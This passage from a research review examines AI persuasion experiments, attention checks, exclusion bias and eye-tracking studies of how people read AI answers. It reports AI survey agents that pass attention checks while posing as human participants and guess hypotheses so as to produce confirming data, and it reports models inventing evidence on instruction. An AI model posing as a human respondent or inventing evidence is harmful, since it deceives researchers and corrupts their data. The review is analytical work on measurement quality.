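| Treatment, after dropping 30 opponents | 60 | 10 | 45.7 |
| Control, after dropping 30 undecided people | 30 | 40 | 32.9 |

If the researchers drop the 30 opponents and the whole control group passes, the useless message appears to raise support by almost 8 points. Equal failure rates would not solve the problem. If 30 undecided people in the control group find the neutral text dull and fail their question, both groups lose 30 people and the false effect grows to almost 13 points. The error could also lower the estimate if supporters skim the message because they already agree with it.

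Aronow and colleagues prove the point in general and give a real example in which different kinds of people failed at similar rates. Two versions of the nuclear weapons experiment had failure rates of 6.4% and 7.5%, but women made up about 25% of those who failed one version and 64% of those who failed the other. Dropping the people who failed made that experiment's findings look weaker than they were.

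The bias can reverse the sign of an effect. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) showed participants a short biography of a Colorado judge, and told some of them that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. The endorsement lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. The researchers then looked only at people who, after reading the biography, placed themselves close to the judge ideologically. Among these people, the endorsement seemed to raise support by 0.26 points. It had made the judge look more conservative, so the people who felt close to her were more conservative in the treatment group than in the control group.

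Researchers often make the mistake of selecting participants by, or adjusting for, something the treatment could have affected. Montgomery and colleagues found this in 35 of 75 experimental studies published in three leading political science journals between 2012 and 2014. About a quarter of the 75 dropped participants on such grounds. A reader of an AI persuasion study should therefore check whether participants were excluded before or after random assignment, because the number excluded doesn't by itself show how much the exclusion could have biased the results.

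The simplest remedy is to analyze everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to. Comparing the groups then gives the *effect of assignment*, which is the average effect on everyone offered the message, whether or not they read it. Aronow and colleagues recommend focusing the analysis on this effect because random assignment is enough to justify it.

### Checks before the message

Researchers can still screen safely if the check comes before random assignment, because the message can't affect who passes. Montgomery and colleagues recommend this order even when the check is unrelated to the experiment's subject. A persuasive message might tire some participants or engage others, which could change how they answer later questions.

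An early check keeps the comparison fair, but the result applies only to the kind of people who pass. If the answer moves the 70% who pass by 10 points and would have moved the other 30% by 2, the study's estimate of 10 points is correct for its participants, but the average for everyone who signed up would have been 7.6.

Oppenheimer and colleagues recommend making people repeat the check until they pass, which keeps inattentive people in the sample. But it also turns people who would have skimmed into careful readers, which is a serious drawback for estimating everyday persuasion. Although the study then covers a wider range of people, their behaviour is even further from ordinary use.

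### AI agents that pass the checks

All of this assumes that the participant is a person. Westwood built a survey-taking AI agent on OpenAI's o4-mini model and gave it 20 standard attention checks 300 times each. The agent made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. Nine of the checks tested reading comprehension, so even the harder kinds of question offered little protection. Since o4-mini is now an old model, current ones should do at least as well on such checks.

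Agents could distort a persuasion experiment by guessing the expected result and answering to match it. Westwood gave the agent a well-known political science experiment that tests whether people are less willing to support a US military strike when the target is a democracy, and asked it to guess the study's purpose. It guessed correctly in 84.7% of trials when the target was a democracy and in 96.3% when it was not. Westwood warns that agents can produce data that falsely confirm a researcher's hypothesis. If 5% of a sample were agents that moved 40 points towards the message to match the expected result, and the human participants moved 10, the average measured shift would be 11.5 points. Removing people who failed attention checks would slightly increase the agents' share of the sample.

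The experiment shows that an agent can pass, but not how many agents take part in real studies, and Westwood acknowledges that no precise measure of this exists. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, the most recent comparison, ran a series of detection tests on seven platforms and found high variance, so a result from one platform may be a poor guide to another.

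Detection tools may also do better than ordinary attention checks. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that Prolific's authenticity checker identified all 125 AI-completed surveys and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. However, the study's lead author works for Prolific, and the test covered only five AI systems. Even for those systems, the true miss rate could be about 2%, despite there being no misses in 125 surveys.

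Fraud by humans may be a larger problem than bots. Researchers have traced some apparent bots to people in other countries who fill in surveys for money, some of whom speak little English, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. Respondents with little English may be unable to follow a 600-word argument even if they try.

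A correct answer to an attention check used to be reasonable evidence that a person had read at least that item. It is now weaker evidence, unless the researchers have good reason to think a person gave the answer. A 99% pass rate in an online sample could mean that nearly everyone read carefully, or that some of the participants were bots.

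## What AI persuasion experiments measured, and how they held attention

Researchers who study AI persuasion hold people's attention mainly through the task. Participants usually have to chat with a model, and it is hard to reply sensibly without reading at least some of the model's last message. Most researchers also add attention checks, minimum times or compulsory turns. Their estimates therefore apply to people who received a fair amount of AI text and had several reasons to read it.

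### The largest set of experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues published the largest body of evidence in *Science* in December 2025. Their three experiments had 76,977 participants if each response is counted separately, but many people took part more than once. Counted by Prolific account, there were 42,357 people, all UK adults. Each time, they talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions, such as reaching net-zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more.

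Recruits first had to write a few sentences about the one thing they would change about the world, and why. GPT-4 checked whether each answer was coherent, and people who failed could not take part. Its instructions included a wish to eradicate malaria as an example of a pass and "i love dogs and cats" as a fail. A later question about news habits contained a hidden instruction to pick a particular answer. Participants then rated the policy on three scales and explained their view in their own words. They had therefore done a fair amount of reading and writing before the conversation with the model began, and people who dislike either had probably left.

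A computer then assigned most participants to a model that tried to persuade them. Most of the control group also had a conversation about topics such as dogs, printed books or Android phones. Conversations lasted between two and ten turns.

The persuasive conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points on average, and by 15.2 points among people who initially opposed the model's position. The most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training reached 15.9 points. Model size mattered less than many people had feared, since ten times as much computing power in training went with a gain of only 1.6 points. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point. Extra training aimed at persuasion could matter more. Hackenburg and colleagues report that it raised the effect of one small open-source model from about 6 points to 9.

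Only 1.7% to 3.5% of participants, depending on the experiment, left after random assignment without rating the policy again. The rate varied somewhat between groups. In the third experiment, 2.0% of the control group left, compared with 4.5% of those who talked with the model Grok-3. The main findings held when the researchers assumed that everyone who left had kept their original opinion. Because so few people left, the effect of assignment was almost the same as the effect among people who completed a conversation. The two effects would not be so close for a chatbot whose users leave whenever they like.

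The researchers surveyed participants again a month after the first experiment and found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. This is modest evidence that participants did more than glance at the arguments, because the elaboration likelihood model links lasting opinions to careful thought.

### Conversation against a single message

Some participants got a 200-word persuasive message and could not reply. A message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it 2.94 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points, and the conversation moved it 3.60 points more. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the conversations as 41% (GPT-4o) and 52% (GPT-4.5) more persuasive than the messages. The 52% matches their figures, but 2.94 is 48% of 6.1, so the conversations were probably about 50% more persuasive for both models.

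The single-message results may matter more for partial reading. Single messages produced about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation, yet 200 words take about 50 seconds to read at 238 words a minute, while the persuasive conversations averaged nine minutes. If persuasion rose in proportion to time, 50 seconds would have produced an effect of less than one point.

A *dose-response curve* shows how far a person's opinion moves depending on how much of a message they read. This comparison suggests that the curve rises steeply at first and then flattens, so the effect on someone who reads a little could be more than proportional to the amount they read. If the same held for the answer about road charging, cutting a 10-point effect to 2 points because the bus-stop reader saw a fifth of the text would underestimate the effect on that reader.

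There are two reasons for caution. A model limited to 200 words will fit its whole case into them, but the first 120 words of a 600-word answer may contain little more than an introduction. The bus-stop reader, who sees only the start of a long argument, could therefore be persuaded much less than someone who reads a complete short one. The comparison also changed several things at once. Participants in conversations received more text, spent part of their nine minutes typing, and could raise objections for the model to answer. Any of these differences could have produced the extra three points or so.

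Hackenburg and colleagues regard this result as conclusive. Their samples were much larger than those of Argyle and colleagues, who found no such advantage for conversation. Both results may be right, because the extra turns in Argyle's experiments gave people few new arguments. A conversation may persuade more only when it adds new material or addresses a person's particular doubts.

### What the figure of 0.30 points per claim means

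*Information density* is the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues consider it a key reason some of their models and instructions persuaded more than others.

The researchers randomly assigned one of eight prompts, or sets of instructions, to each persuasive conversation. One prompt told the model to tell stories, another to appeal to the person's moral values, and another to listen first and argue later, a technique called deep canvassing. The information prompt told it to lead with facts and evidence the person was unlikely to know. This prompt moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a basic prompt that only asked the model to be as persuasive as it could. Deep canvassing and moral appeals did worse than the basic prompt.

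The researchers then used GPT-4o to count 466,769 claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Its counts agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. The researchers compared the average number of claims for each prompt with the average opinion afterwards. Each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.30 points of persuasion, with a 95% interval from 0.23 to 0.38.

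The slope of 0.30 points per claim comes from comparing prompts. It doesn't measure the effect of each claim a person reads, so it can't show how much smaller the effect is for someone who stops early. Suppose the answer about road charging contains ten claims and moves attentive readers by 10 points, but the bus-stop reader stops after two claims. Subtracting 0.30 points for each of the eight unread claims would give an effect of 7.6 points, while scaling by reading depth, as in the earlier example, would give 2. We can't tell from the slope which estimate is closer to the truth.

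The prompts differed in more than the number of claims. The information prompt also told the model to begin with its most compelling evidence, use analogies and address common misconceptions. Under deep canvassing, the model used its first turns to ask questions. The slope therefore reflects the combined effect of all these differences, not just the number of claims. GPT-4o counted the claims the models wrote, whether or not participants read them.

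The slope also leaves most of the persuasion unexplained, so a persuasion effect is not just the sum of its claims at 0.30 points each. An average conversation contained 5.6 claims, which at that rate account for 1.7 points of the average 9.4-point effect. If the line continued down to zero claims, a conversation with no checkable facts would still move opinion by nearly 8 points. Few conversations were like that, so the line may not be reliable there.

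*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) later tested the same information prompt in two US experiments with 19,145 participants in total, and found no overall advantage over a plain prompt. In the first experiment, the information prompt raised the share of people who took the chatbot's side by 19.6 percentage points on college tuition for illegal immigrants and 13.9 points on the minimum wage, compared with 21.0 and 13.3 for the plain prompt. These figures count people who take a side, so they aren't comparable with average shifts on a 0–100 scale. In the second experiment, the information prompt made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0.

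Chen and colleagues also had a model rate each conversation in the second experiment for its use of sources, evidence and numbers. Conversations with higher ratings did not shift opinions more. This comparison was correlational and could hide a real benefit of evidence, because the persuading model might produce more of it when a participant resists. Still, the 0.30 figure should probably be read as a result about one set of models and prompts in the UK.

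Claims also became less accurate as models made more of them. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information prompt, and a fact-checking model rated 62% of them accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to invent evidence whenever that would help, its claims became slightly less accurate and it persuaded no better. But participants who had time to read everything were persuaded most in the conditions where models made many claims and got more of them wrong.

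### Why paid participants kept talking

The persuasive conversations averaged seven turns, five more than participants needed to earn their fee. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as a sign that people found it engaging to discuss politics with an AI. It is at least evidence that participants did more than the minimum. They sent an average of 6.1 messages each and received 7.3.

The control group makes that explanation less convincing. In the first experiment, the control group chatted about pets, phones or books and sent an average of 6.8 messages in their first conversation, while people who discussed politics sent 6.9. In the second, the control group sent slightly more messages than the main persuasion group (5.3 against 4.9). The political conversations were noticeably longer only in the third, at 5.8 messages against 5.0. Model quality also made little difference. Participants sent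 6.5 messages to the smallest model, which has about half a billion parameters, and 7.5 to GPT-4o.

Much of the seven-turn average therefore probably reflects how people behave in a paid chat. The participants had signed up for a survey, set aside time for it and passed a test of their willingness to write. Workers on such platforms may also worry that a researcher will reject work that looks rushed. The average is good evidence that these participants kept taking part, but not that people would spend nine minutes discussing road charging unpaid.

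Hackenburg and colleagues call this problem perhaps the most important limit on AI persuasion in the real world, because many people have little interest in politics and many other demands on their attention. They cite preliminary work, including an advertising trial, which suggests that the most persuasive conditions may also be the hardest to bring about. They argue that comparisons between models or prompts should carry over to other settings better than the absolute sizes of the effects. That is reasonable when the samples of people differ but less safe when attention differs, because a skimmer may miss more of an answer whose evidence is deep in long paragraphs than of a short emotional appeal.

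### Persuading people to sign petitions

Moving a slider commits a participant to nothing, so a shift in opinion might not lead to any action. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and three universities, tested whether AI could get people to sign real petitions. The researchers collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults in two experiments. The petitions covered subjects such as nuclear weapons, electoral reform and the treatment of mother pigs.

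Participants talked with a current model for two to ten turns, while a control group talked with one about a neutral topic such as recycling. Everyone could then sign a petition, which meant opening it, entering their name and email address, agreeing to receive updates from the campaign and clicking to sign. They could stop at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished.

The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Participants in the first experiment also gave the campaign an average of 8 pence more of their bonus, and were 11.3 points more likely to leave money they had raised with the campaign instead of moving it to another charity. The effect on a tedious clicking task that earned money for the campaign was smaller and less reliable, and depended on a single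 petition about child poverty. Demand effects are still possible, since people might sign to please a researcher, but giving a real name and email address is a bigger commitment than moving a slider.

The strategies that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. The information prompt was among the best at raising support for a petition, but it was the weakest of eight strategies at getting people to sign, increasing signing by 16.2 points. A combined strategy, which let the model choose among all the techniques, increased it by 23.7 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signing increased mainly among people who did. Hackenburg and colleagues compare this to the difference between persuading voters and mobilising them.

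A discount for partial reading might therefore need to differ between actions and opinions. Someone who already favours road charging might sign a petition for it without reading all the evidence, as long as they see the request. If so, skimming would reduce signatures less than it reduces changes of mind. This is a hypothesis, because the experiments didn't vary how much people read. The comparison between opinions and actions also rests on only 15 conditions in the first study and eight in the second, too few to rule out a moderate link between the two.

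The conversations averaged 4.9 turns and seven minutes. A bot test and an attention check removed very few people. In the first experiment, 73 of the 8,412 randomly assigned participants failed the attention check, and in the second, 66 of 10,317 did. Both rates are below 1%, far lower than those for the trickier checks that other researchers have used. So few exclusions could not have created effects of this size. The low rates could mean that participants were unusually attentive or that the check was easy.

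Participants earned about £12 an hour, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that payment gave the models "a degree of captive attention" that might not exist elsewhere. They suggest that the main obstacle to this kind of persuasion may be getting people to engage, since every strategy they tried worked reasonably well once a conversation had started.

### How other experiments secured attention

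Other recent studies have used different safeguards, and some had aims other than changing opinions on policy.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned some participants before a chat that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in people's views by about 48%. In Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, a chatbot posed as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with the participant on an issue the participant had chosen. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 US adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first talked the dilemma through with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and others read a fixed AI-written text.

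| Study | How the researchers secured attention | What they observed |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (opinions) | Writing test, attention check, two compulsory turns | Average of 7 turns and 9 minutes |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (petitions) | Bot test, attention check, at least two turns | Average of 4.9 turns and 7 minutes |
| Argyle and colleagues | Six compulsory turns | Some people spent only seconds on the treatment |
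| Chen and colleagues, first experiment | At least 30 seconds on the page, with an automatic move to the next page after 500 | Median of 7 turns, with 614 words from the chatbot and 68 from the participant |
| Orchinik and Rand | Attention and bot checks, three compulsory exchanges | 312 of 2,361 and 144 of 1,555 recruits failed the checks |
| Kim and colleagues | Written opinion of at least 100 characters, then up to four exchanges | Median of about 30 seconds' reading per turn |
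| Rahman and colleagues | Written advice after a chat of up to ten minutes | Advice that reused words and ideas from the chat |

The 30-second minimum in Chen and colleagues' first experiment was long enough to read only about a fifth of the 614 words in a typical conversation. Compulsory turns are stronger evidence of reading, because participants have to type something each time, but a reply can be as short as "ok". The typical participant in that experiment wrote 68 words in total, or about ten a turn. That is enough to show that they followed the general drift, but not that they read all of the roughly 90 words in each AI reply.

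Requiring participants to take several turns may also hide some of the ways people protect themselves. Participants who had read Orchinik and Rand's warning still had to complete three exchanges with a model they now had reason to distrust. An ordinary user who got the same warning could close the chat, so the warning's total effect might be larger outside a study. In the second of Orchinik and Rand's two experiments, 7.9% of participants who saw no warning dropped out after random assignment, compared with 10.3% and 11.6% of those who saw each of the two versions. These differences were small enough to be chance, but they are consistent with some people leaving because of the warning.

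### Signs of reading inside the experiments

Few persuasion experiments report how long people spent on each message, but Kim and colleagues did. Their software recorded when each chatbot message appeared and when the participant responded. The median participant took about 30 seconds to read a message and another 30 to 45 seconds to write a reply. Reading times stayed fairly steady across turns, so there was little sign that people stopped reading as the conversation went on. The researchers also calculated reading speed from these times and the message lengths, and the result was consistent with an earlier eye-tracking study of normal reading.

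These are still dwell times, and we can learn little from a median about the fastest quarter of participants. But the figures make it plausible that the typical paid participant in a short chat reads most of what the model writes. Each conversation had at most four exchanges, so this required only about two minutes of reading. Participants might not read as steadily for nine minutes, or through a single 600-word answer that doesn't require a reply.

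Kim and colleagues also asked participants afterwards what position the chatbot had taken. Of 1,983 participants, 1,456 answered in line with the position it was meant to take, and the effects on polarisation were larger among them. This is weak evidence that attention increases the effect, because the question came after the conversation, and dropping the other participants may have left groups that aren't comparable. Some of those dropped may also have read every word but found the chatbot unconvincing as a Republican.

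Evidence on whether more text persuades more is harder to find. Chen and colleagues report how many words each of three models wrote in their first experiment, which allows a rough comparison. A software fault lost the conversations with a fourth model, GPT-4.1.

| Model | Median turns | Median words from the chatbot | Effect on immigrant tuition | Effect on minimum wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 644 | 22.4 points | 15.9 points |
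| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 534 | 20.9 points | 14.1 points |
| Grok 4 | 7 | 648 | 18.8 points | 12.7 points |

Grok wrote as much as Claude but persuaded less, while Gemini persuaded slightly more than Grok with over 100 fewer words. Participants typed the most to Grok (a median of 81 words, against 61 for Claude and 66 for Gemini), even though it persuaded least. With three models, any pattern could be a coincidence, and the models also differed in what they wrote.

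Hackenburg and colleagues assigned prompts at random, which allows a better comparison, though of turns rather than words. Deep canvassing produced the longest conversations. In the first conversation of the first experiment, participants whose model had no personal information about them sent an average of 7.9 messages under deep canvassing, 7.2 under the basic prompt and 6.8 under the information prompt. Yet the information prompt was the most persuasive, and deep canvassing was among the least. Extra turns evidently add little persuasion if the model uses them to ask participants how they feel.

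Rahman and colleagues instructed their models not to recommend anything. Even so, compared with people who read the fixed text, those who chatted moved their priorities towards personal goals, such as achievement, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale. The shift had almost disappeared by the next task. Participants' later advice contained words and ideas specific to their own chats, which is unusually direct evidence that they had taken in some of the text. It can't show how much they took in, because a person could pick up a phrase from the first paragraph and ignore the rest.

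Taken at face value, these comparisons suggest that once people have received several hundred words, the content matters more than the number of words. That would fit a dose-response curve that flattens at higher word counts. But none of these studies randomly varied the length of the AI's text while keeping its arguments the same, and none let people skip the text and still measured their opinions. They also provide little evidence about the low end of the curve, where a person reads 50 or 100 words of a longer answer, because their designs led nearly everyone to read more than that.

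The part of the curve that paid participants reach may also depend on conversations that other people would avoid. Kim and colleagues found that participants were most satisfied when a chatbot from their own party agreed with them. When it disagreed, satisfaction fell by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, and people were less willing to have a similar discussion again. A model has to disagree with someone to change their mind. Participants in these experiments generally stayed to hear the disagreement, but Kim and colleagues doubt that committed partisans would seek it out.

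## What eye tracking and scrolling show about reading AI answers

Few persuasion experiments record how far down an AI answer each participant reads. Researchers who want to improve chatbots and search engines have measured this more directly by tracking people's eyes, mouse movements and scrolling. They rarely measured opinions, so their studies can't be used to estimate persuasion effects. But the results show roughly how much of an answer people look at, and which parts.

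### What each instrument records

| Instrument | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory eye tracker | Where on the screen the eyes pause, and for how long | The recorded position can drift onto a neighbouring line |
| Webcam gaze estimate | A rough estimate of where the person is looking | Errors grow when the head moves or the camera is poor |
| Mouse position | Where the pointer is | People often leave the pointer still while they read |
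| Scroll depth | The lowest part of the text that has appeared on screen | People can scroll past text without reading it, or read the first screen without scrolling |
| Review time | How long the answer is open before the person moves on | The total includes daydreaming and other tasks |

A laboratory eye tracker records eye position many times a second. Software then separates *fixations*, the brief pauses in which people take in text, from the rapid jumps between them, in which people take in almost nothing. Researchers usually match each fixation to the nearest word.

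This matching can hide skimming. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, corrected for drift with a rule: if a person's gaze seemed to move to the right and onto a different line, the software put it back on the line the person had been reading. The rule suits people who read line by line, but a skimmer whose eyes did jump down and to the right would appear to have kept reading the same line.

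Fixations don't prove which words a person understood, because people can look at a word without understanding it, and practised readers can take in short words such as "the" without looking straight at them.

Even people who have worked on a text can miss much of what is in it. In *TraceMind*, Mei, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked 62 young adults to use GPT-5.4 to help them write an announcement or an advert for a roommate. The writing took about 22 minutes on average. Straight afterwards, participants answered four-option questions about facts in the drafts they had submitted, and got 74% right. If they guessed at random whenever they didn't know, they recognised about 66% of the facts.

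Mei and colleagues also used records of mouse activity, scrolling and editing to train a model to predict which facts each person would recognise. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on recognised and missed facts, was 81%, compared with 50% for guessing. Sustained activity, such as going back to a passage or revising it, was particularly informative. A single pause or scroll reveals much less, and someone who only reads a chatbot's answer makes no edits for the model to use.

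### Short answers in a laboratory

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 24 people as they compared pairs of AI answers and chose the better one. All had at least a master's degree, and they could skip questions they felt unqualified to judge. The answers averaged 58 words, which take about 15 seconds to read. Even so, participants' eyes never stopped on 51% of the words.

This is close to the coverage in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, where annotators did a similar task. People can take in some words without fixating on them, so neither result means that they read only half of each answer. But the laboratory participants were highly educated, had only a few sentences to read and had to judge them. People probably don't read a 600-word answer on a phone more thoroughly than that.

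Participants also spent slightly more time per word on answers that raters for an earlier dataset had rejected than on answers those raters had preferred. The raters were not the 24 participants, so the difference may reflect the quality of the writing, since clumsy sentences take longer to read. Longer reading times therefore don't necessarily mean more interest, let alone more agreement.

### Paid workers with webcams

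*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence on longer answers. Its dataset, IFLLM, covers 1,336 tasks by Mechanical Turk workers. In each task, workers picked a topic from a list of Wikipedia titles and asked at least three questions about it. They saw one answer at a time in 641 tasks, and two answers from different models side by side in the other 695. They had to rate what they had read before asking another question, and they summarised the conversation at the end.

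They also had to spend at least 90 seconds on the conversation. At 238 words a minute, a person can read about 360 words in that time. Workers who saw side-by-side answers had at least six to read, so those who spent only the minimum time could read about 60 words of each, even if they spent no time typing or rating.

Chang and colleagues recruited experienced workers, at first only those with Amazon's "master" status and later also those with at least 10,000 approved tasks and a 97% acceptance rate. To calibrate the webcam software, workers clicked on eight buttons around the screen while looking at them, and they could continue only if the software reached 70% accuracy. The software then estimated about ten times a second which character they were looking at. These estimates are probably too rough to show whether someone read a particular word, but they can show roughly how far through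 an answer a person got.

On average, workers gave more attention to the early part of an answer than to the rest. They reached the end of short answers quickly and went back over the text. In longer answers, they stayed near the beginning for more of the session and moved on more slowly.

Some of that slower progress comes from how Chang and colleagues measured it. They rescaled every session to the same length, so their curves show how far through an answer people were at each fraction of the session, not how many words they read per minute. Someone who reads at a constant speed will finish a 50-word answer early and spend the rest of the session rating it or typing, but will be partway through a 400-word answer for much longer. But constant speed would not explain why the later parts of long answers got less attention. That pattern fits better with people stopping early or speeding up.

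Mouse position matched gaze poorly in short answers and much better in longer ones, where workers had to move the pointer into the text box to scroll. But the instructions encouraged workers to point at what they were looking at, which probably made the match closer than it would be in ordinary use. Mouse position also can't be used to estimate gaze on phones, which have no pointer.

Chang and colleagues grouped sessions with similar gaze patterns. In some sessions, people read steadily to the end. In others, they read up to a point and then turned back, or barely read the answer. The grouping doesn't explain why these patterns occurred. Some of the sessions with little reading may have come from workers who lost interest, and others from webcams that lost track of their eyes.

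The researchers also required that, on average, at least 75% of each worker's gaze records fall within the answers and that the furthest point the worker looked at be at least 30% of the way through. Of the 83 workers, 39 (47%) failed one or both requirements. Chang and colleagues then checked the written summaries and removed 24 workers (29%) whose summaries were weak or non-committal. Those 24 had done only 9.4% of the tasks.

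Some of the 47% of workers who missed the 75% standard may still have been reading, since a person could miss it by looking at the rating scale or the keyboard, or because of a poor camera. The 30% standard was lenient, since a worker could meet it and still leave most of every answer unread. Although these workers were experienced, paid for the job and aware that a webcam was tracking their eyes, it is doubtful that most of them read everything.

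Workers tended to read further into answers they preferred, but it's unclear whether liking an answer made them read more or the reverse. If the opening of the road-charging answer annoys a driver and they close it, their opinion has reduced how much they read. Simply comparing people who read a lot with people who read a little would then make reading look more persuasive than it is.

Gaze and mouse records also show only a little about what people think of an answer. A statistical model using these records correctly picked which of two answers people preferred 64% of the time, compared with about 55% for models that used only the text.

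### AI summaries above search results

Many people come across AI-written text without opening a chatbot, because Google shows summaries called AI Overviews above some search results. In *An Eye Tracking Study*, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) had 36 people do ten searches on copies of Google pages in a Melbourne laboratory, with no time limit. A tracker recorded their gaze 120 times a second.

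Participants looked at the AI Overview for an average of 27.3 seconds per search, and at the ten links below it for 14.8 seconds in total. The gap was wider per word, at 170 milliseconds for the overview and 34 for the links. Normal reading takes about 250 milliseconds a word, so the average participant looked at an overview for about two-thirds of the time needed to read it in full. That is enough time to read two-thirds of it closely or to skim all of it.

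Position probably explains part of the gap. Participants spent about four times as long looking at the 44% of the page visible without scrolling as at the rest. The overview was always at the top, so the experiment can't separate the appeal of AI text from the effect of its position.

More attention did not go with more trust. Of the 33 participants who wrote about trust, 15 trusted the ordinary results more and 12 preferred the AI Overview. The researchers left out political and health topics, and 26 of the 36 participants had a master's degree or a doctorate, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the public reads political arguments.

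*The first-ever UX Study of Google’s AI Overviews*, published in Growth Memo in 2025, reported that the median scroll depth within an overview was 30%. Kevin Indig, who writes a newsletter about search marketing, and Eric Van Buskirk recruited 69 US adults through Prolific, 42 on phones and 27 on desktop computers, and paid them $8 each to carry out eight Google searches while thinking aloud. Six of the searches were meant to produce an AI Overview.

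Two search-marketing companies sponsored the study, and the newsletter used the results to advise businesses on getting their brands mentioned near the top of an overview. This commercial purpose doesn't make the median wrong, but the published figures contain an error. The newsletter also gives an average scroll depth of 75%, but if half of the values are 30% or lower and none can exceed 100%, the average can't be higher than 65%. The averages for different kinds of search ranged from 34% to 54%, which fit the median much better.

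Goodwin warned in *Most users only read a third of Google's AI Overviews* that the sample was small, but the headline equates scrolling with reading. Someone who read all the visible text without scrolling inside the box would score 0%. Participants spent an average of 30 to 45 seconds on an overview, long enough to read about 120 to 180 words. The overviews in the Melbourne experiment had about 160 words, judging by the gaze times. Participants could have read far more than a third of an overview that long. However, thinking aloud took up some of their time, and the people who coded the recordings judged that 86% of participants had skimmed.

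The coders also logged only the parts of a page that held a person's attention for about five seconds or more, so the 30% figure leaves out people who ignored the overview or only glanced at it.

People scrolled further when more was at stake. Average scroll depth was 52% for a question about the health risks of sweeteners and 34% for a search for a discount code. If chatbot users behave similarly, someone who drives into the city centre every day will read more of the answer about road charging than someone who never goes there.

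None of these figures applies directly to chatbots. Pew Research Center (2025) found that the median AI summary in Google searches was 67 words long, and the longest in its sample was 369. Reading 30% of a 67-word summary means reading about 20 words, while reading 30% of a 600-word answer means reading 180. People using Google also have other results to look at and may not have wanted an AI answer, whereas chatbot users asked for one and can reply to it.

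In *Users behave differently in AI Overviews vs. AI Mode*, Indig (2026) reports from 846,000 browsing sessions that Google's AI Overviews lead people to compare results, while people tend to accept what they get in AI Mode, Google's more conversational form of search.

### Enough time to read, but half the mistakes missed

Participants in *Is That Clear?* spent an average of 80.7 seconds reviewing an answer when the model had not first asked them clarifying questions. The answers were about 200 words long and take about 50 seconds to read, so the average was long enough to read the whole answer and reread part of it. They dealt with everyday decisions, such as which earbuds or car to buy. All 180 participants came from Prolific and had to wait at least 20 seconds before they could move on.

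The 80.7 seconds could be too low as a measure of reading time, because timing started only once the whole answer had appeared and left out any reading people did while the text was arriving. It could also be too high, because it includes the time they spent checking the answer against their instructions or opening its sources.

The researchers planted a mistake in two of the three answers each participant saw. One answer, for example, gave a two-week delivery time for a smart lock that had to be installed within a week. At the end, the researchers explained each mistake and asked whether the participant had noticed it. Participants who had not been asked clarifying questions said they had noticed 50% of the mistakes, compared with 40% for those who had, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Some participants may have claimed to notice mistakes they had missed, so the true figures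 could be lower.

Participants accepted the flawed paragraph in 24% of cases when they reported noticing the mistake, and in 92% when they reported missing it. Most readers of a long answer about road charging could similarly miss a false traffic figure, even if they had the answer open long enough to read it in full.

Participants who answered clarifying questions spent less time on the answers but accepted more of them unchanged (60%, compared with 46%). The shorter reading time may not have caused the extra agreement, because these participants also felt better understood and got answers that matched preferences they had just expressed. But the result does show that less attention doesn't always come with less influence, at least for practical recommendations.

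### Which findings recur

The best-supported finding is that people pay more attention to the beginning of an AI answer than to the end. Chang and colleagues found this with webcams, and it fits the behaviour of the annotators in *Tracing How Annotators Think* and of Duggan and Payne's skimmers. Adjusting an estimate of persuasion for average reading depth will therefore reduce it too much for an argument in the first paragraph and too little for one in the last.

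Incomplete reading also recurs among people who have a reason to read, namely the annotators and the workers in Chang and colleagues' webcam study. Two very different tests, one of facts in people's own drafts and one of planted mistakes, suggest that people can spend long enough on a text to read it and still miss much of its content.

Several other results each come from a single sample. One sponsored study of 69 people found a median scroll depth of 30%, and a study of 24 people found that readers spend longer per word on rejected answers. The experiment on clarifying questions was larger, but it would need to be replicated before anyone could assume that such questions generally shorten reading.

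Nearly all the participants in these studies received some reward, and they knew researchers were recording them, which probably made them read more carefully than usual. In pilot sessions, Allawati and colleagues noticed that people took longer when a researcher stayed in the room, so they left participants alone for the main experiment. On the other hand, people using AI outside a study choose their own questions, and may care more about the answers than participants whose questions came from a researcher.

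## What chatbot logs show about reading in everyday use

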